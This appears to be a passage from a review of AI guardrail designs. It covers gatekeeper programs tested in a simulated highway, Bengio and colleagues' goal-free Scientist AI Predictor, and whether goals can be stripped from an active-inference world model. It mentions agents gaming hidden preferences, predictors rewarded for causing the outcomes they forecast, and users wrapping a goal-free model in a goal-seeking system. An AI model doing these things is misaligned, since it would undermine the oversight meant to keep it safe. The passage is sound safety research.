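A gatekeeper is a separate program that watches an agent and intervenes when it predicts trouble. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, give the gatekeeper its own preferred distribution, which the people affected can specify and the agent can't see. Overseers can then change this distribution without changing the agent, and hiding it should make loopholes harder for the agent to exploit.

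Walters and colleagues tested gatekeepers in a simulation of 24 vehicles on a highway. Twelve were background traffic. The other 12 started with an aggressive driving style called Hotshot, and gatekeepers controlled none, 4 or all of them. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, ten steps ahead, and averaged its estimate of risk with those of its neighbours. If the risk rose above 2.2, the gatekeeper switched its vehicle to a Defensive style, and it switched the vehicle back when the risk fell below 1.8. They ran each set-up 1,200 times for up to 80 steps.

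| Set-up | Result |
|---|---|
| All 12 always Hotshot | Fast, with many more crashes than Defensive |
| All 12 always Defensive | Fewest crashes, but slower |
| 4 of 12 with gatekeepers | Slightly fewer crashes than Hotshot |
| 12 of 12 with gatekeepers | About as few crashes as Defensive for the first half of the run, then more |

With all 12 gatekeepers, vehicles also drove nearly as fast as Hotshot ones in the first half of the run. Around step 25, their combined score for speed, safe distance and crashes was clearly better than with either fixed style. For most of the run, only 10 to 40 percent of vehicles were in Defensive mode.

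These results are good evidence that looking ahead can make simulated traffic safer, but they are weak evidence about active inference. The gatekeepers could observe the traffic fully, so Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms from their measure of risk. They acknowledge that this made it identical to ordinary expected utility, with later steps counting for less. The vehicles also followed fixed driving rules and did no learning, so the experiment couldn't show whether hiding the preferences prevents an agent from gaming them.

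A gatekeeper for a general-purpose agent would need a much broader model. Worden argues that AI does much of its harm through people's reactions, so a guardrail must model the social and mental worlds as well as the physical one, and that the model must consist of explicit symbols, or nobody could prove anything about it. A gatekeeper that modelled people this well would satisfy the condition about covering overseers. If it also chose its interventions by comparing futures with a goal, its own safety would need to be assessed.

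### Keeping the model and removing the goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a guardrail meant to understand the world without preferring any outcome. One part generates theories that explain the available data, and another uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to act, and goals. Scientist AI has intelligence but very limited means to act, and it is supposed to have no goals.

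*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version. Its central component, the Predictor, learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset that distinguishes facts from claims. If someone writes "AI will never surpass humans", the dataset records only that a person wrote this, and the Predictor must infer whether it is true. The Predictor likewise treats expressions of human desires as evidence to explain rather than as goals to imitate.

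Training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what its answers cause. Suppose a predictor announces that a bank will fail, customers panic, and the bank fails. Training that scored the announcement against this outcome would reward the predictor for causing the failure. Training on a fixed dataset gives no such reward. This is the sharpest contrast with active inference, because an active-inference system can reduce the mismatch between its model and the world by changing either one, while the Predictor's training can reduce it only by changing the model.

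Any planning takes place in ordinary program code around the Predictor. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), this code proposes a software patch, the Predictor forecasts the patch's effects, and the system installs it only if the forecast meets fixed safety thresholds. The Predictor also checks its own answers. If the chance of harm is 0.1 percent when the system withholds an answer and 1 percent when it releases it, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 2.31. The system withholds the answer if this increase is above its threshold.

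Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. Such a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that pattern. If a disaster required 20 particular underestimates, and each had an independent 1 in 10 chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be $10^{-20}$. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a gap in the data could cause all 20 at once. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes of this kind or deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they don't give an algorithm for it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most designs of this type differ greatly from the usual way of training leading models, so developers may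 be slow to adopt them.

### Whether active inference permits the separation

Tomáš Gavenčiak and David Hyland co-wrote both Da Costa and colleagues' proposal and the 2026 paper on Scientist AI, although the two works seem to conflict. In the proposal, an agent's preferences come from its world model. If that were true of every world model, nobody could remove an agent's goals and keep its world model.

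In a built agent, a programmer can separate the world model from the part that selects actions. The programmer can delete the preferred distribution and the rule that scores policies by expected free energy, and keep the likelihood table, the transition table and the procedure for updating beliefs. The remaining program can still be used to predict what would happen if someone took an action. Making the preferred distribution flat would not be enough, because an agent with no preferred outcomes still acts to gain information. The programmer has to remove expected free energy altogether, and the program is then no longer an active-inference agent.

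It also matters when a designer removes an agent's goals. Torresan and colleagues found that an agent's goals affect how much it learns about its surroundings, because they affect where it goes. A model taken from a trained agent may therefore be accurate along the routes that served its old goals and poor elsewhere. Scientist AI avoids this by learning from a fixed dataset from the start, but if everyone in the dataset did the same thing in a given situation, the data alone can't show what a different action would have caused.

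Even if a model has no goals, someone can build a system around it that does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out the answers. The combination would resemble Carlsmith's example of a company run by four programs, none of which has the goal of making the company rich. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the Predictor, so overseers would still have to examine the whole system for goals that someone has added outside the Predictor.
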